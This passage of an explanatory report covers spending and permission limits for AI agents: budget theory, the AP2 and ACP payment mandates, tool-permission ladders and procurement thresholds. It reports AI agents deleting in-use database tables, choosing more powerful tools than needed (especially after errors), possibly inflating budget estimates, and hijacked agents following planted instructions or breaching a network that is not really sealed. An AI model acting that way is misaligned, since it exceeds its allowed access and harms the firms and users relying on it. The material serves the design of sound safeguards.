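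A limit on the total can also be combined with limits on its parts. *Delegating Resource Allocation* (Galperti, 2015) studies an agent that divides a fixed sum among several categories and favours some of them too much. The best policy may set a floor or cap on a category that the agent and the principal value equally, because the agent's overspending on other categories changes how much is left for that one. Without a floor on training, for example, a department that overspends on equipment might take the money from training, even though it values training as much as the firm does.

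### Choosing the period

Orders usually arrive one at a time, so an agent has to decide how much to spend on today's order before it knows what tomorrow's will require. A fixed total still aligns its interests with the firm's, because the equation above holds whatever sequence the needs arrive in. But later orders have to make up for unexpected needs earlier on. If a firm places 21 orders a month and the agent must spend exactly $105,000, the first order typically differs from the amount needed by about $140 and the last by about $3,650.

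This is one source of the rush to spend before a budget expires. If early needs are low, the agent has money left over and no other use for it. If the total is only a ceiling, the agent wastes no more than its usual $2,000 on each remaining order. But a department that expects next year's budget to be cut by whatever it leaves unspent has a reason to spend everything. Letting it carry money forward removes the deadline, much as the refilled account does in Malenko's model of capital budgets.

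A longer period averages out more of the variation in need, but it also lets the agent spend more money at once. The table assumes that the agent places one order per working day, that needs are independent from one order to the next, and that the agent must spend exactly the total.

| Period | Orders | Total available | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | $5,000 | $2,887 |
| Week | 5 | $25,000 | $1,951 |
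| Month | 21 | $105,000 | $1,203 |
| Year | 250 | $1,250,000 | $451 |

Separate $8,000 caps give $1,713. The weekly budget does worse than this, and the monthly budget does clearly better. The annual budget is the most accurate, but a malfunctioning agent could spend $1.25 million on the first day. The firm can keep most of the accuracy by adding a $12,000 limit on each order and a limit on orders per day, since neither restricts ordinary business. A mandate, the signed statement of what an AI agent may buy, can also combine a limit per purchase with a limit over time.

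An agent with a calendar-month budget can also spend $105,000 on the last day of one month and the same again the next morning. A rolling limit on spending over the previous 30 days prevents this. A budget per task suits jobs whose cost the firm can predict, but if the agent can open new tasks itself, it can split a purchase across them.

Long periods also help less when the needs of different orders rise and fall together. If a fifth of the variation in need is common to all orders, as in a year when every price rises, the typical miss under a total fixed in advance stays above about $1,290 however many orders the total covers. The firm could revise the budget during the year, but then the agent has a reason to exaggerate early needs.

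Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks*, study this problem for a government that tends to spend too much and whose need this year partly predicts its need next year. If needs were unrelated from year to year, the same limit each year would be best. Because they persist, the best rule depends on past needs. High need now loosens later limits, and low need restores them. Expecting those later limits influences what the government does today. When the later year comes, though, the government would rather set a new rule, so this rule needs more commitment than a constant cap.

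### Shared budgets for AI agents

Budgets for AI agents may limit money, computing power, response time or tokens, the small pieces of text that providers count to measure use. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, report that colleagues have run through research budgets alarmingly fast and that one student accidentally used up a whole course's tokens. Many providers set usage limits in response, but users complain that these limits stop the agent partway through a task, wasting the tokens already used.

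Squared loss is a poor model for work that may be useless if it stops early. It treats a small shortfall as a minor error, which is right for a purchase order that is 10% too small but may be wrong for a program that stops 10% short of completion. A budget for such work should include a check, before each task starts, that enough remains to finish it.

The theory also assumes that the agent divides its budget well, which current systems do not always do. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe experiments by Hamri and Talgam-Cohen (2026) on coding projects with several stages, such as planning, writing and testing. In one version, an AI agent divided the budget among the stages directly. In the other, it only estimated the quality that different amounts of money would buy at each stage, and a conventional algorithm calculated the division. The budgets were 80%, 50% or 30% of what an unrestricted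 run would use. The algorithm preserved more of the quality, and its advantage grew as the budget got tighter and the project harder. Earlier experiments had similarly found that agents could predict what a task would need but were less able to work out the best division.

That finding supports having the agent supply the estimates, which only it can make, and having a fixed procedure allocate the shared budget. But an agent that wants more money for its own stage could inflate its estimate, so the procedure works best when the estimating agent has no stake in the allocation.

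### Charging each action against a reserve

A budget in money doesn't limit actions that cost nothing but could do great harm, such as deleting a database table. In the May 2026 study that includes the coupon test, Chen proposes counting the harm an action might do against the budget. Before the agent acts, the system compares the action with a fixed safe alternative, such as a draft for a person to approve or a trial run that changes nothing, and makes a cautious estimate of the extra loss the action could cause. If the remaining budget covers that amount, the system sets it aside and the action goes ahead. Otherwise the system uses the safe alternative or escalates the request.

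Reading data, adding records and making small payments do not draw on the agent's reserve. Other actions do, and the agent does not get the amount back if no harm follows. Several agents can share one reserve. The system locks each amount as it sets it aside, so two agents cannot both use the same remainder.

If the estimate for each action is reliable, the design bounds the total loss with a chosen probability. Limiting the chance of any shortfall to 5% over 20 actions means that each estimate can be too low only 0.25% of the time. More actions therefore require more caution on each, because the reserve guards against every bad surprise. In the purchasing example, more orders made the budget more accurate because that budget reduces the average error, in which surprises offset one another.

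Chen tested the system in four environments and measured the reserve at which half of the authority the agent requests is granted. Riskier actions count for more in all but the database tests.

| Environment | Material | Reserve for half the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Customer refunds | 5 simulated scenarios | 289 |
| Online shop | 30 published records of an AI agent's work | 576 |
| Airline bookings | 30 published records of an AI agent's work | 1,014 |
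| Database changes | 360 runs by three AI models | 6,457 |

The largest figure is 22 times the smallest. Much of that spread comes from the study's prices, since deleting a table alone costs about 6,400 units. The database figure is also uncertain, because one passage puts it above 8,000, the largest reserve tested there, while the summary table gives 6,457.

The database runs show that a small increase in such a budget can stop it from preventing harm. With a reserve of 6,250, no run deleted a table, and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, 53% of runs deleted one, and the average loss was $947. A reserve limits how much harm an agent can risk, but it is not a test of whether a particular deletion is a good idea.

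Chen gives figures for a static cap, a single threshold applied to each action, only in the refund simulator:

| Rule | Share of authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | $302 |
| Static cap | 75% | $287 |
| Reserve of 400 | 63% | $52 |
| Reserve of 700 | 77% | $147 |
| Reserve of 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

At about the same level of authority, the reserve leads to half the loss that the static cap does. But the comparison tests only one static cap against several reserve levels, and a better-placed cap might have made the difference smaller. The five scenarios are also invented, and the author chose the losses in them.

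In a separate live test, three models worked on two database tasks, with five runs of each combination. A reserve of 500 prevented the loss in all 30 runs. With a reserve of 6,500, two of the models deleted an in-use table in all five runs, and the third did so in two. After a first refusal at the lower reserve, the models proposed between 1.0 and 2.4 further chargeable actions on average, so systems have to be designed for repeated attempts.

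These results show that the mechanism runs, that a tight reserve blocks expensive actions, and that a limit on each action misses split payments. But there are too few results, and they depend too much on assumed prices, for a firm to use them to set its reserve or estimate what it would gain by replacing a static cap. A firm could learn more by replaying its own agents' past actions under both rules, using losses from its own records.

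## Writing spending limits for AI agents

If a spending limit exists only in an AI agent's instructions, the agent may misread it, or an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore it. To enforce the limit, a payment system outside the agent has to check each purchase and refuse any that breaks the rules. Two open standards define how to write limits that such a system can check. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards. Stripe, OpenAI and Meta built the other, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* dates the latest specification to April 2026.

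### The fields of a mandate and a token

Under AP2, a user who wants an agent to shop on its own first approves an "open" mandate, which contains the limits. Once the agent has found something to buy, it signs a "closed" mandate, which names one merchant and an exact price. The credential provider, which supplies the card or account details for the purchase, compares the two mandates and releases a payment credential only if the purchase meets every limit. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code for this check, so a language model cannot approve a $210 purchase when the limit is $200.

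The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) uses a payment token that stands in for the buyer's card and works only within set limits. The table compares the fields in AP2's *Payment Mandate* with those in ACP's *Delegate payment*.

| Field | AP2 mandate | ACP token |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A range with a maximum and an optional minimum | A maximum |
| Currency | Must match the purchase | Required |
| Merchant | Optional list of permitted merchants | One merchant and one checkout session |
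| Expiry | Optional, ideally no longer than the task needs | Required |
| Repeat purchases | Optional frequency, number of purchases and total budget | None |
| Confirmation by a person | Either of the final purchase or of the limits in advance | No field |
| Purchase outside the limits | Error receipt and no payment credential | The token does not work |

A single AP2 amount range can set a cap, with or without a minimum, but it cannot express a rule with a gap, such as one that permits only $5,000 or $10,000. A firm that wants such a rule can define its own type of constraint if it also specifies how to check that constraint. The range applies to the final amount, so the cap has to leave room for delivery and tax.

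One example mandate in AP2's documentation allows an agent to spend up to $200 at a single merchant and expires after an hour. It writes the limit as 20000 because its amount range is in cents. But the same documentation gives a sample range with a maximum of 100.50 and a sample budget of 1000.00, which look like dollars. A developer who writes 200 for a $200 limit may get a limit of $2, an error that will soon be noticed. Entering a $1,000 budget as 100000 may set a limit of $100,000, and the developer may miss the mistake. Before relying on a mandate, a firm should check that the system refuses a purchase just above the intended limit.

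If the user will be away when a purchase is made, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the agent to repeat back what it has understood. The user then confirms with a fingerprint or similar check. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can call the user back, and the card issuer can demand further proof of identity. Many people would prefer to approve the purchase itself. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many shoppers remain wary of giving an agent the final say.

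AP2 has no standard constraint that requires an agent to ask for approval above a set amount, such as $8,000. A firm can get the same effect by giving the agent an open mandate up to $8,000 and having it bring any larger purchase to a person, who approves the final checkout directly. This is the threshold with an escape clause from the theory of costly review. After a refusal, the agent may look for a cheaper item and try again. Under the specification, agents should not present another open mandate until they have received a rejection, so that one approval cannot be used for several purchases. But a hijacked agent may ignore this rule, so the credential provider should keep its own record of the mandates an agent has used.

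An ACP token does less to limit the agent. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the token's maximum to match the transaction total. The token stops the seller from charging more than that total and stops a thief from using it elsewhere, but an agent that pads its orders by $2,000 will create a token for the padded amount. A firm using ACP therefore has to apply its cap before the agent creates the token.

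Stripe's own tokens may later allow repeated use. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a $10 maximum, lasts 24 hours and keeps a running total of the money taken. Stripe's Ruby library also includes a recurring interval, after which the allowance resets. OpenAI first built ACP around purchases inside ChatGPT. According to AAIF, a foundation for AI-agent standards, OpenAI narrowed the scope to finding products in March 2026, which left merchants more room to run their own checkouts.

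### What the card networks add

When a purchase goes through a card network, AP2 requires the network to check the mandate too. Visa and Mastercard also have their own programmes. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), describes trials in which agents put purchases together under predefined limits. The networks register agents and give them cryptographic signatures and network tokens, so that a seller can tell a legitimate agent from a malicious bot. The usual card controls still apply, including the issuer's rules and checks for unusually rapid payments.

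These rules are still developing. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that both networks have released products for managing the risks of agents and are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared way to identify them. *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the networks were using payments between businesses to write the rules for agent purchases. Identification keeps impostors out, but a registered agent with a valid token can still order the wrong thing or follow an attacker's instructions.

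### How much a hijacked agent can spend

The most a firm can lose to a malfunctioning or hijacked agent is

largest permitted purchase × number of purchases before someone stops the agent.

For the purchasing agent that overspends by $2,000, the best cap against bias is $8,000. If the payment system allows it one order per working day and the firm can afford to lose at most $40,000, the cap the firm needs depends on how often someone checks the account.

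| Account checked | Orders between checks | Largest loss with an $8,000 cap | Cap that meets both aims | Typical miss with that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 1 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $1,713 |
| Weekly | 5 | $40,000 | $8,000 | $1,713 |
| Every two weeks | 10 | $80,000 | $4,000 | $2,875 |
| Monthly | 21 | $168,000 | $1,905 | $4,232 |

If the firm checks every two weeks, it has to halve the cap that corrects for bias. The agent then does worse in ordinary business than it would with no cap, when it typically misses by $2,000. With monthly checks, the cap falls to $1,905, and every order is for that amount because the agent always wants at least $2,000. Checking every week is a much cheaper way to bound the loss. Limiting each two-week total to $40,000 would not avoid the problem, because ten orders need $50,000 on average.

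The calculation depends on the limit of one order a day. Without it, an agent that placed an order every minute could spend $480,000 in an hour under the same $8,000 cap per order. AP2 makes it easy to leave out such a limit. Its recurrence field has an "on demand" setting, and both the number of purchases and the total budget are optional. A mandate that allows $200 per purchase on demand and leaves both blank doesn't limit total spending before it expires. A mandate for twelve monthly payments of up to $200 limits the total to $2,400, and a user who reads each monthly statement will probably stop it after one or two bad payments.

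*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar system for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. A sample policy allows 100 units per payment, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month. A hijacked agent could spend the daily 500 within seconds and reach the weekly 2,000 on the fourth day. The user can freeze the agent at any time, but a freeze does not recall payments the system has already signed, so any estimate of the possible loss should include them.

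Several other things can raise the number of purchases:

- **Several mandates.** Ten open mandates for $200 each expose the user to a loss of $2,000.
- **Several currencies.** Wang's system keeps a separate limit for each currency and never adds them up.
- **Helper agents.** Wang's system charges a helper's spending to the budget of the agent above it. AP2 leaves the passing of mandates between agents to future versions.

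A list of permitted merchants reduces the likely loss without lowering the cap. An attacker who can only order from the firm's regular suppliers cannot send the money to their own account, and the firm may be able to return the goods.

All of these limits fail if the agent can get around the check. In Wang's design, the component that signs payments also checks them against the policy, and it reads the amount and recipient from the payment itself instead of relying on what the agent declares. It keeps its spending records where the agent cannot change them. Wang notes that the guarantee no longer holds if a hijacked agent can reach the signing function directly.

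### What enforcement costs

There is little evidence on how much such checks slow agents down or how often they block good purchases. Wang sets targets of a median delay below 200 milliseconds, no more than 5% of legitimate requests blocked or sent to the user, and at least 90% of unauthorised requests blocked automatically. Wang specifies a test with 1,500 invented requests but leaves the results to a later report. The software's 208 tests check whether the code works, not whether it meets these targets.

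The blocking target is also a poor fit for the design. The full system sends every request that fails a check to the user, so stopping a bad payment depends on how carefully the user reads the request. Fifty of the 1,000 planned attacks pass every check individually, for example by using up the daily allowance in a few minutes with payments that are each within the limits.

The targets suggest that most of the delay would come from waiting for the user's approval. A request for approval expires after 30 minutes by default. If 5% of legitimate requests waited nearly that long, the average delay across all requests would be about 90 seconds, or 450 times the 200 milliseconds allowed for the automatic check. For the firm with 21 orders a month, about one order a month would be late, which hardly matters for office supplies. But one of AP2's examples is an agent told to buy concert tickets as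 soon as they go on sale, and these may sell out within half an hour. Davidovic and Tourpe add that waiting for approval can leave a company short of cash at the wrong moment or weaken its protection against price changes.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Legal responsibility depends partly on whether the agent acted within its authority. Davidovic and Tourpe, citing a 2025 analysis by Shukanayev, say it also depends on whether the agent's own conduct or the user's instructions caused the harm. Either side may be liable, and the line between them is unclear.

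Suppose a user approves up to $200 for running shoes, and the agent buys the wrong size for $180. The payment is within the mandate, so the user has a weak case for calling it unauthorised. In the IMF note's classification of risks, account holders who give broad mandates bear the cost of unexpected payments, while payment companies bear the cost of disputes. The user may still be able to return the shoes. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant and its payment processor remain responsible for refunds and chargebacks (card payments that a bank reverses).

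The user would be in a stronger position if the size were in writing. AP2 pairs each payment mandate with a checkout mandate that states what the agent may buy, and the merchant has to check the checkout mandate. If it specifies the size, the agent has no authority to buy the wrong one, even at a permitted price.

Suppose the agent buys a $250 pair under the $200 mandate. The credential provider should have refused to release the payment details, so if the purchase goes through, someone has probably skipped a check. The signed mandates and receipts help to show who did. AP2 supplies this evidence but leaves the rules on liability to the payment networks. The IMF note lists payment companies among those exposed when nobody can trace a payment to a proper authorisation, but users can lose money too.

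The hardest case is when a user's instruction is missing from the mandate. Suppose the user tells the agent to spend no more than $150, but the mandate allows $200 and the agent spends $180. The bank sees a valid payment and has no record of the conversation. Davidovic and Tourpe note that it is hard to separate unauthorised use from a user's negligence under existing rules when an agent makes something up and misdirects the money. The developer might be liable under product liability law, but that law is poorly suited to software whose behaviour can change after release.

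PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a discussion of this problem at a banking conference in November. An enforcement attorney from New York said the rule should be that AI providers bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, so the card chosen in a mandate can affect how much the user gets back. While the rules remain uncertain, a user should set the limit at an amount they could afford to lose without a refund.

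## Writing tool permissions for AI agents

Tools are harder to cap than spending because they do not always fit on one scale. A cap on tools makes sense only if the firm can arrange them in levels, with each level including everything below it.

### Tools that form a ladder

For a customer database, the levels might be:

1. read records
2. draft changes for a person to apply
3. change records
4. delete records
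5. administer the database, including who else may use it

A cap at level 3 lets the agent read, draft and change, but not delete or administer. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar set of levels to test agents that handle email, online shops and files. The levels run from viewing summary information, such as the number of unread messages, to operating on many folders or accounts at once. They separate changes the user can undo from actions the user can't undo.

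A ladder ranks permissions without measuring how far apart they are. The formulas for the best cap relied on those distances, since a purchase that is $2,000 too large is twice as far off as one that is $1,000 too large. The step from changing to deleting may matter far more than the step from reading to drafting, so the firm has to estimate how much harm each step could cause.

The firm also has to check that an agent capped at one level cannot do the damage that a higher level would allow. An agent that may change a record but not delete it can still overwrite every field with blanks. A cap at level 3 therefore protects the data only if the system keeps earlier versions.

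### Permissions with no smallest choice

Real permissions often overlap without either containing the other. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) studied tables listing what each Microsoft and Google permission allows. Xu counts one permission as smaller than another only if the second allows everything the first does. For each of nearly 3,800 tasks built from these tables, Xu looked for the smallest set of permissions that was enough to do the task. About 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google tasks had several answers, none smaller than the others.

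One such task is reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. One suitable permission allows 286 operations in 10 services, 144 of which change something. Another allows 565 operations in 27 services, but only 61 change something. A firm would prefer the first if it were worried about leaks and the second if it were worried about damage.

Giving each permission a number does not solve the problem. Microsoft rates its permissions from 1 to 4. For one task, an agent could use a permission that gives access to 355 operations or one that gives access to 11, and both are rated 4. Under the two main ways of granting access, the ratings are equal for 67% and 74% of the pairs in which neither option contains the other. They are also equal for 61% of the pairs that do have a clear order, partly because four levels are too few.

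Microsoft or Google could remove these dilemmas by adding permissions. If two options are each enough for a task, everything the task needs lies in their overlap, so a new permission covering only the overlap would be smaller than both. Until they do, Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant. The tasks come from the structure of the tables, not from records of working agents, so the study does not show how often an agent would face this choice in practice.

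### Harmless permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose one tool lets an agent read confidential customer files and another lets it post on the firm's public website. Leaking the files requires access to them and a way to send information outside the firm. An agent with both tools has both, so it can publish the files by mistake or because an attacker planted instructions in something it reads.

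If the firm decides on each tool separately, it must either allow the dangerous combination or give up one of the tools. A better rule lets the agent use either tool in a session, but not both. This rule is a budget of one unit per session, and each tool uses one unit.

A dangerous combination of permissions can also be spread across several agents. One agent might read the files and save a summary in a shared folder, and a second agent that can't access the files might then post the summary. The traditional remedy, separation of duty, gives the two permissions to different people. It works less well for agents that exchange messages, because a message can carry secrets or hostile instructions.

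*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find such routes in advance. The firm draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It keeps only the arrows between agents whose permissions span parts of the organisation that are distant or sensitive enough to meet a threshold it chooses. It then treats everything an agent could bring about by following the arrows as part of that agent's authority. This includes cases where an agent cannot open a file but can approve another agent's request to open it. The method finds routes that the permissions leave open, whether or not any agent would use them.

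### Trading one activity for another

When permissions are set as amounts, the firm can let an agent do more of one activity in exchange for doing less of another. Suppose a marketing agent decides each week how many customers to email and how many records to update. For each task, the right number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, and the agent wants to do 600 more than that.

With separate limits, the best the firm can do is fix both numbers at 500, and the typical miss is 289. If it instead fixes the total at 1,000 and lets the agent divide it, the typical miss falls to 204. For example, when the right numbers are 800 emails and 400 updates, the agent chooses 700 and 300.

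A fixed total also helped with purchase orders. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2022) shows that for two decisions with the same bias, if the bias is at least half the range, as it is here, no rule beats a limit on the total, even if the firm may use lotteries. With a smaller bias, the best rule is more complicated.

For an agent that wants only 250 more emails and 250 more updates, the best separate limits are 750 of each. The best joint rule lets the agent exceed 750 on one activity if it does less of the other. Past 750 emails, the agent generally has to give up fewer updates for each further email than for the one before. On a graph, the edge of the permitted area bends inwards, so no limit on a sum can describe it.

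Few firms would want to explain such a rule to their staff. A plain limit of about 1,150 on the total already reduces the typical miss from 204 to 179, so a firm could reasonably settle for that. Kleiner also shows how to weight the total. If the agent overdoes emails by twice as much as updates, each email should count twice as much toward the limit as each update.

### What the task needs and what is worth granting

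Security engineers usually set permissions by the principle of least privilege, which means that an agent should use only the privileges necessary to complete the job (*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle to which tools an agent can see, whether it needs a tool at the current step, what details it may enter (such as a recipient or an amount), what data it gets back, and what authority it may pass to a helper agent.

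Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. In the economic theory of delegation, the decision depends on whether the agent will use a permission well enough to justify granting it, so the two approaches can lead to different permissions.

Suppose an agent has to tidy up 100 duplicate customer records. It should change 90 to inactive and delete the other ten because those customers asked the firm to erase them. The agent can tell which are which, but the firm would have to read all 100 to find out. In this database, permission to delete covers every customer record.

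The agent cannot finish the job without deleting, so least privilege grants permission to read, change and delete, and withholds administration.

The economic approach compares costs. Without permission to delete, an employee has to remove ten records by hand at $15 each, or $150 in total. With it, the agent may also delete records that it should have marked as inactive, and each of these mistakes costs $40 to repair. There is also a one in 1,000 chance that an attacker takes over the agent and deletes the whole table, at a cost of $50,000, which adds $50 on average. If the agent wrongly deletes a share x of the 90 records, the permission costs

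$50 + $3,600x.

This is less than $150 only if the agent wrongly deletes less than about 2.8% of the records. At 1%, the firm saves $64 by granting the permission. At 10%, it loses $260 by granting it, so it should withhold the permission even though the task needs it.

The economic approach can also justify broader permissions than least privilege. Suppose only half of all such jobs include records to delete, and nobody knows in advance which ones. For an agent that never deletes wrongly, the permission saves $75 per job on average and costs $50, so the firm gains by granting it for every job. Under least privilege, the agent would get the permission only after finding a record to delete.

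If the firm can easily grant permission for one record at a time, it is better to wait until the agent needs a record, because an attacker could then do little damage. But someone still has to check whether each request is justified. Under both approaches, the firm should withhold a permission that the task never needs, since even a small risk outweighs a benefit of zero.

Granting permissions step by step usually leaves an agent with no more than it needs overall. In 23,448 simulated series of Google operations, Xu took the narrowest sufficient permission at each step and ended with the smallest possible total at least 98.8% of the time. Having an AI model work out the whole list in advance is riskier. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a job needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones, so a firm cannot correct such a list just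 by making it stricter or looser.

### How often agents choose a stronger tool than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly AI agents lean towards powerful tools by giving eleven models 544 simulated tasks. For each task, a model could choose among three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job alone. To change an employee's manager, for example, a model could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error.

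Six of the eleven models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks while they still had an ordinary one to try. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small model Qwen3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five tasks, but in 13 tasks it switched to one after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two. A firm that estimates an agent's bias towards powerful tools from periods without errors will therefore underestimate it.

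General safety training did not reliably reduce overreach. Training to refuse harmful requests lowered one small model's rate of overreach from 68.8% to 62.5% of tasks but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at overreach worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27% with little effect on its general abilities.

*FORTIS* tests agents that use "skills", written guides that describe a kind of task and what the agent may do. In the first test, ten models each chose a skill for 600 requests. They picked one with more power than necessary, or none, in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases. In the second test, the models received a skill with its full written limits and chose tools for 1,543 requests. They failed in 45.2% to 66.6% of cases.

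The models chose the wrong skill at most 16.7% of the time when the wording of a request made clear how much authority the task needed, but at least 75% of the time when it suggested a wider scope than necessary. In the second test, failure rates were also at least 75% when a broader tool required the model to fill in fewer details.

The second test probably overstates the danger. Li and colleagues count any tool outside the expected set as excessive, even a weak one. For the online shop, no model matched the expected set more than 2.2% of the time, which may be due to how the set was chosen as much as to the models.

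Models do much better when told to choose the smallest permission. Xu offered six models a mix of minimal and larger permissions and told them to take the one that added the least authority. They chose a minimal one in 99% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22% of decisions, another option was no riskier on any of Xu's four measures and less risky on at least one.

### Showing the agent what each tool can do

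A developer could label every tool with how much power it gives the agent. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models with the same 544 tasks. Each label gave a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Some runs replaced the labels with an instruction to follow least privilege and retry failed tools, and others used both. The table shows results for five of the models.

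| Model | Overreached: no help | Labels | Instruction | Both | Finished without a powerful tool: no help | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

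Labels describing each tool's power reduced overreach in every model that had much room to improve. Labels in the same format that gave each tool's response time did not, so the models were responding to the information about power.

However, "overreached" here means using a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. With labels alone, most models tried the ordinary tools first but still used a powerful one afterwards. For Qwen3.5-397B, use of a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones fell by 19.3 percentage points, while use after trying them rose by 15.1. The later use was also unnecessary, because every ordinary tool worked on the second call. Adding the instruction to retry turned many of these cases into safe completions.

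An agent can also have a low rate of overreach because it gives up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. It completed only 19.9% of tasks without help and 32.0% with the instruction. A firm comparing agents therefore needs to measure completed work as well as overreach.

### Putting the limit outside the model

Telling an agent not to use a tool may change what it prefers, but the tool stays in its permission set and the agent can still call it. Even with both labels and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool at least once in 39.3% of tasks. A real cap requires software outside the model to check each call and refuse the forbidden ones, as a payment system does with purchases.

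In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built such a check. Its rules cover both the tool and the details of the call, so a rule could let an agent send email only to addresses within the firm. In tests where attackers tried to misuse an agent's tools, the check cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, whether or not it was under attack. A simpler filter stopped fewer attacks and blocked more useful work because it could only allow or forbid whole tools.

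Later systems try to make the rules easier to write or narrower. MiniScope works out a hierarchy of permissions automatically, and AgenTRIM limits the tools available at each step. Their effects on task completion are hard to compare because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, the field has no agreed criteria. The paper recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped.

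Strict enforcement cannot correct a badly written rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that *Progent*'s guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete rules, and that writing them is error-prone. *Progent* can also update its rules during a task, and hostile text in a tool's output might cause it to loosen them.

The boundary can also be in the wrong place. Suppose a firm tests an agent's hacking skills on a network that is supposed to be sealed off, and lets the agent attack any machine it can reach. That permission is reasonable only if the network really is closed. If a wrong setting has left the network connected to the internet, the agent could break into another company's systems without violating any rule.

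Before relying on a boundary, a firm should test it by trying to reach an outside address with the agent's own tools and credentials. It should also list the machines the agent may contact and enforce that list separately, so that one wrong network setting does not remove every limit.

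## Testing a limit against data and moving it

Once a firm has used a cap for about a year, it can check the level against its own records. It might start by counting the orders placed exactly at the cap, but it can't decide from this count alone whether to raise or lower the cap. Suppose all order sizes are equally likely, and three firms each find 40% of their orders at the cap.

| Agent's overspend | Current cap | Orders at the cap | Best cap |
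|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $7,000 | 40% | $9,000 |
| $2,000 | $8,000 | 40% | $8,000 |
| $3,000 | $9,000 | 40% | $7,000 |

In all three firms, the cap binds when the right order is above $6,000, and the right orders in those cases average $8,000. By the averaging rule, the first firm's cap is too low and the third firm's is too high. A firm can tell which case it is in by sampling capped orders and working out from later use and shortages how large each should have been.

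Few firms publish such records, so the best evidence comes from government purchasing. Officials can usually buy with few formalities below a set value, but above it they must hold an open competition or follow stricter procedures. Unlike a plain cap, this threshold lets officials spend more if they meet the extra requirements. If the threshold is too low, the procedures cost more than the waste they prevent, and if it is too high, they prevent too little waste.

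### Counting purchases just below a threshold

Purchases pile up just below a threshold when officials want to avoid the stricter procedures above it. Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they estimate how many purchases of each size there would have been without the threshold and compare those estimates with the actual numbers.

Suppose a smooth curve fitted to purchases of other sizes predicts 100 purchases just below the threshold and 100 just above it, but officials actually made 130 below and 40 above. That is 30 more than predicted below the threshold and 60 fewer above it. If nobody split a purchase, officials shrank 30 purchases to fit under the threshold and gave up the other 30.

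In *Rules versus discretion in public procurement*, Carril (2021) applied this method to US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. Below the "simplified acquisition threshold", an official can work from informal quotations. Above it, the official normally has to write an evaluation plan and score the proposals against it, and bidders may formally protest. The threshold rose from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 fiscal year, and the spike in contracts moved with it.

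Federal budgets also changed in those years, so comparing the two periods directly would be misleading. Carril used contracts below $50,000 and above $300,000, which the change should not have affected, to estimate what would have happened in between if the threshold had stayed at $100,000. The higher threshold led to about 4,000 more contracts a year and over $500 million in extra spending. Officials would otherwise have shrunk about a third of the additional contracts above the old threshold to fit under it, and the rest would not have existed. The same method showed almost no effect in years when the threshold did not change.

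Two findings suggest that the bunching did not come from officials splitting one large purchase into several small ones. The spike looked the same among offices that dealt with a supplier only once in the year, and the number of contracts rose after the limit increased, when there was less reason to split. In Colombia, however, Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025) found both shrinking and splitting, in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*. An analyst has to separate the two because only shrinking changes total spending.

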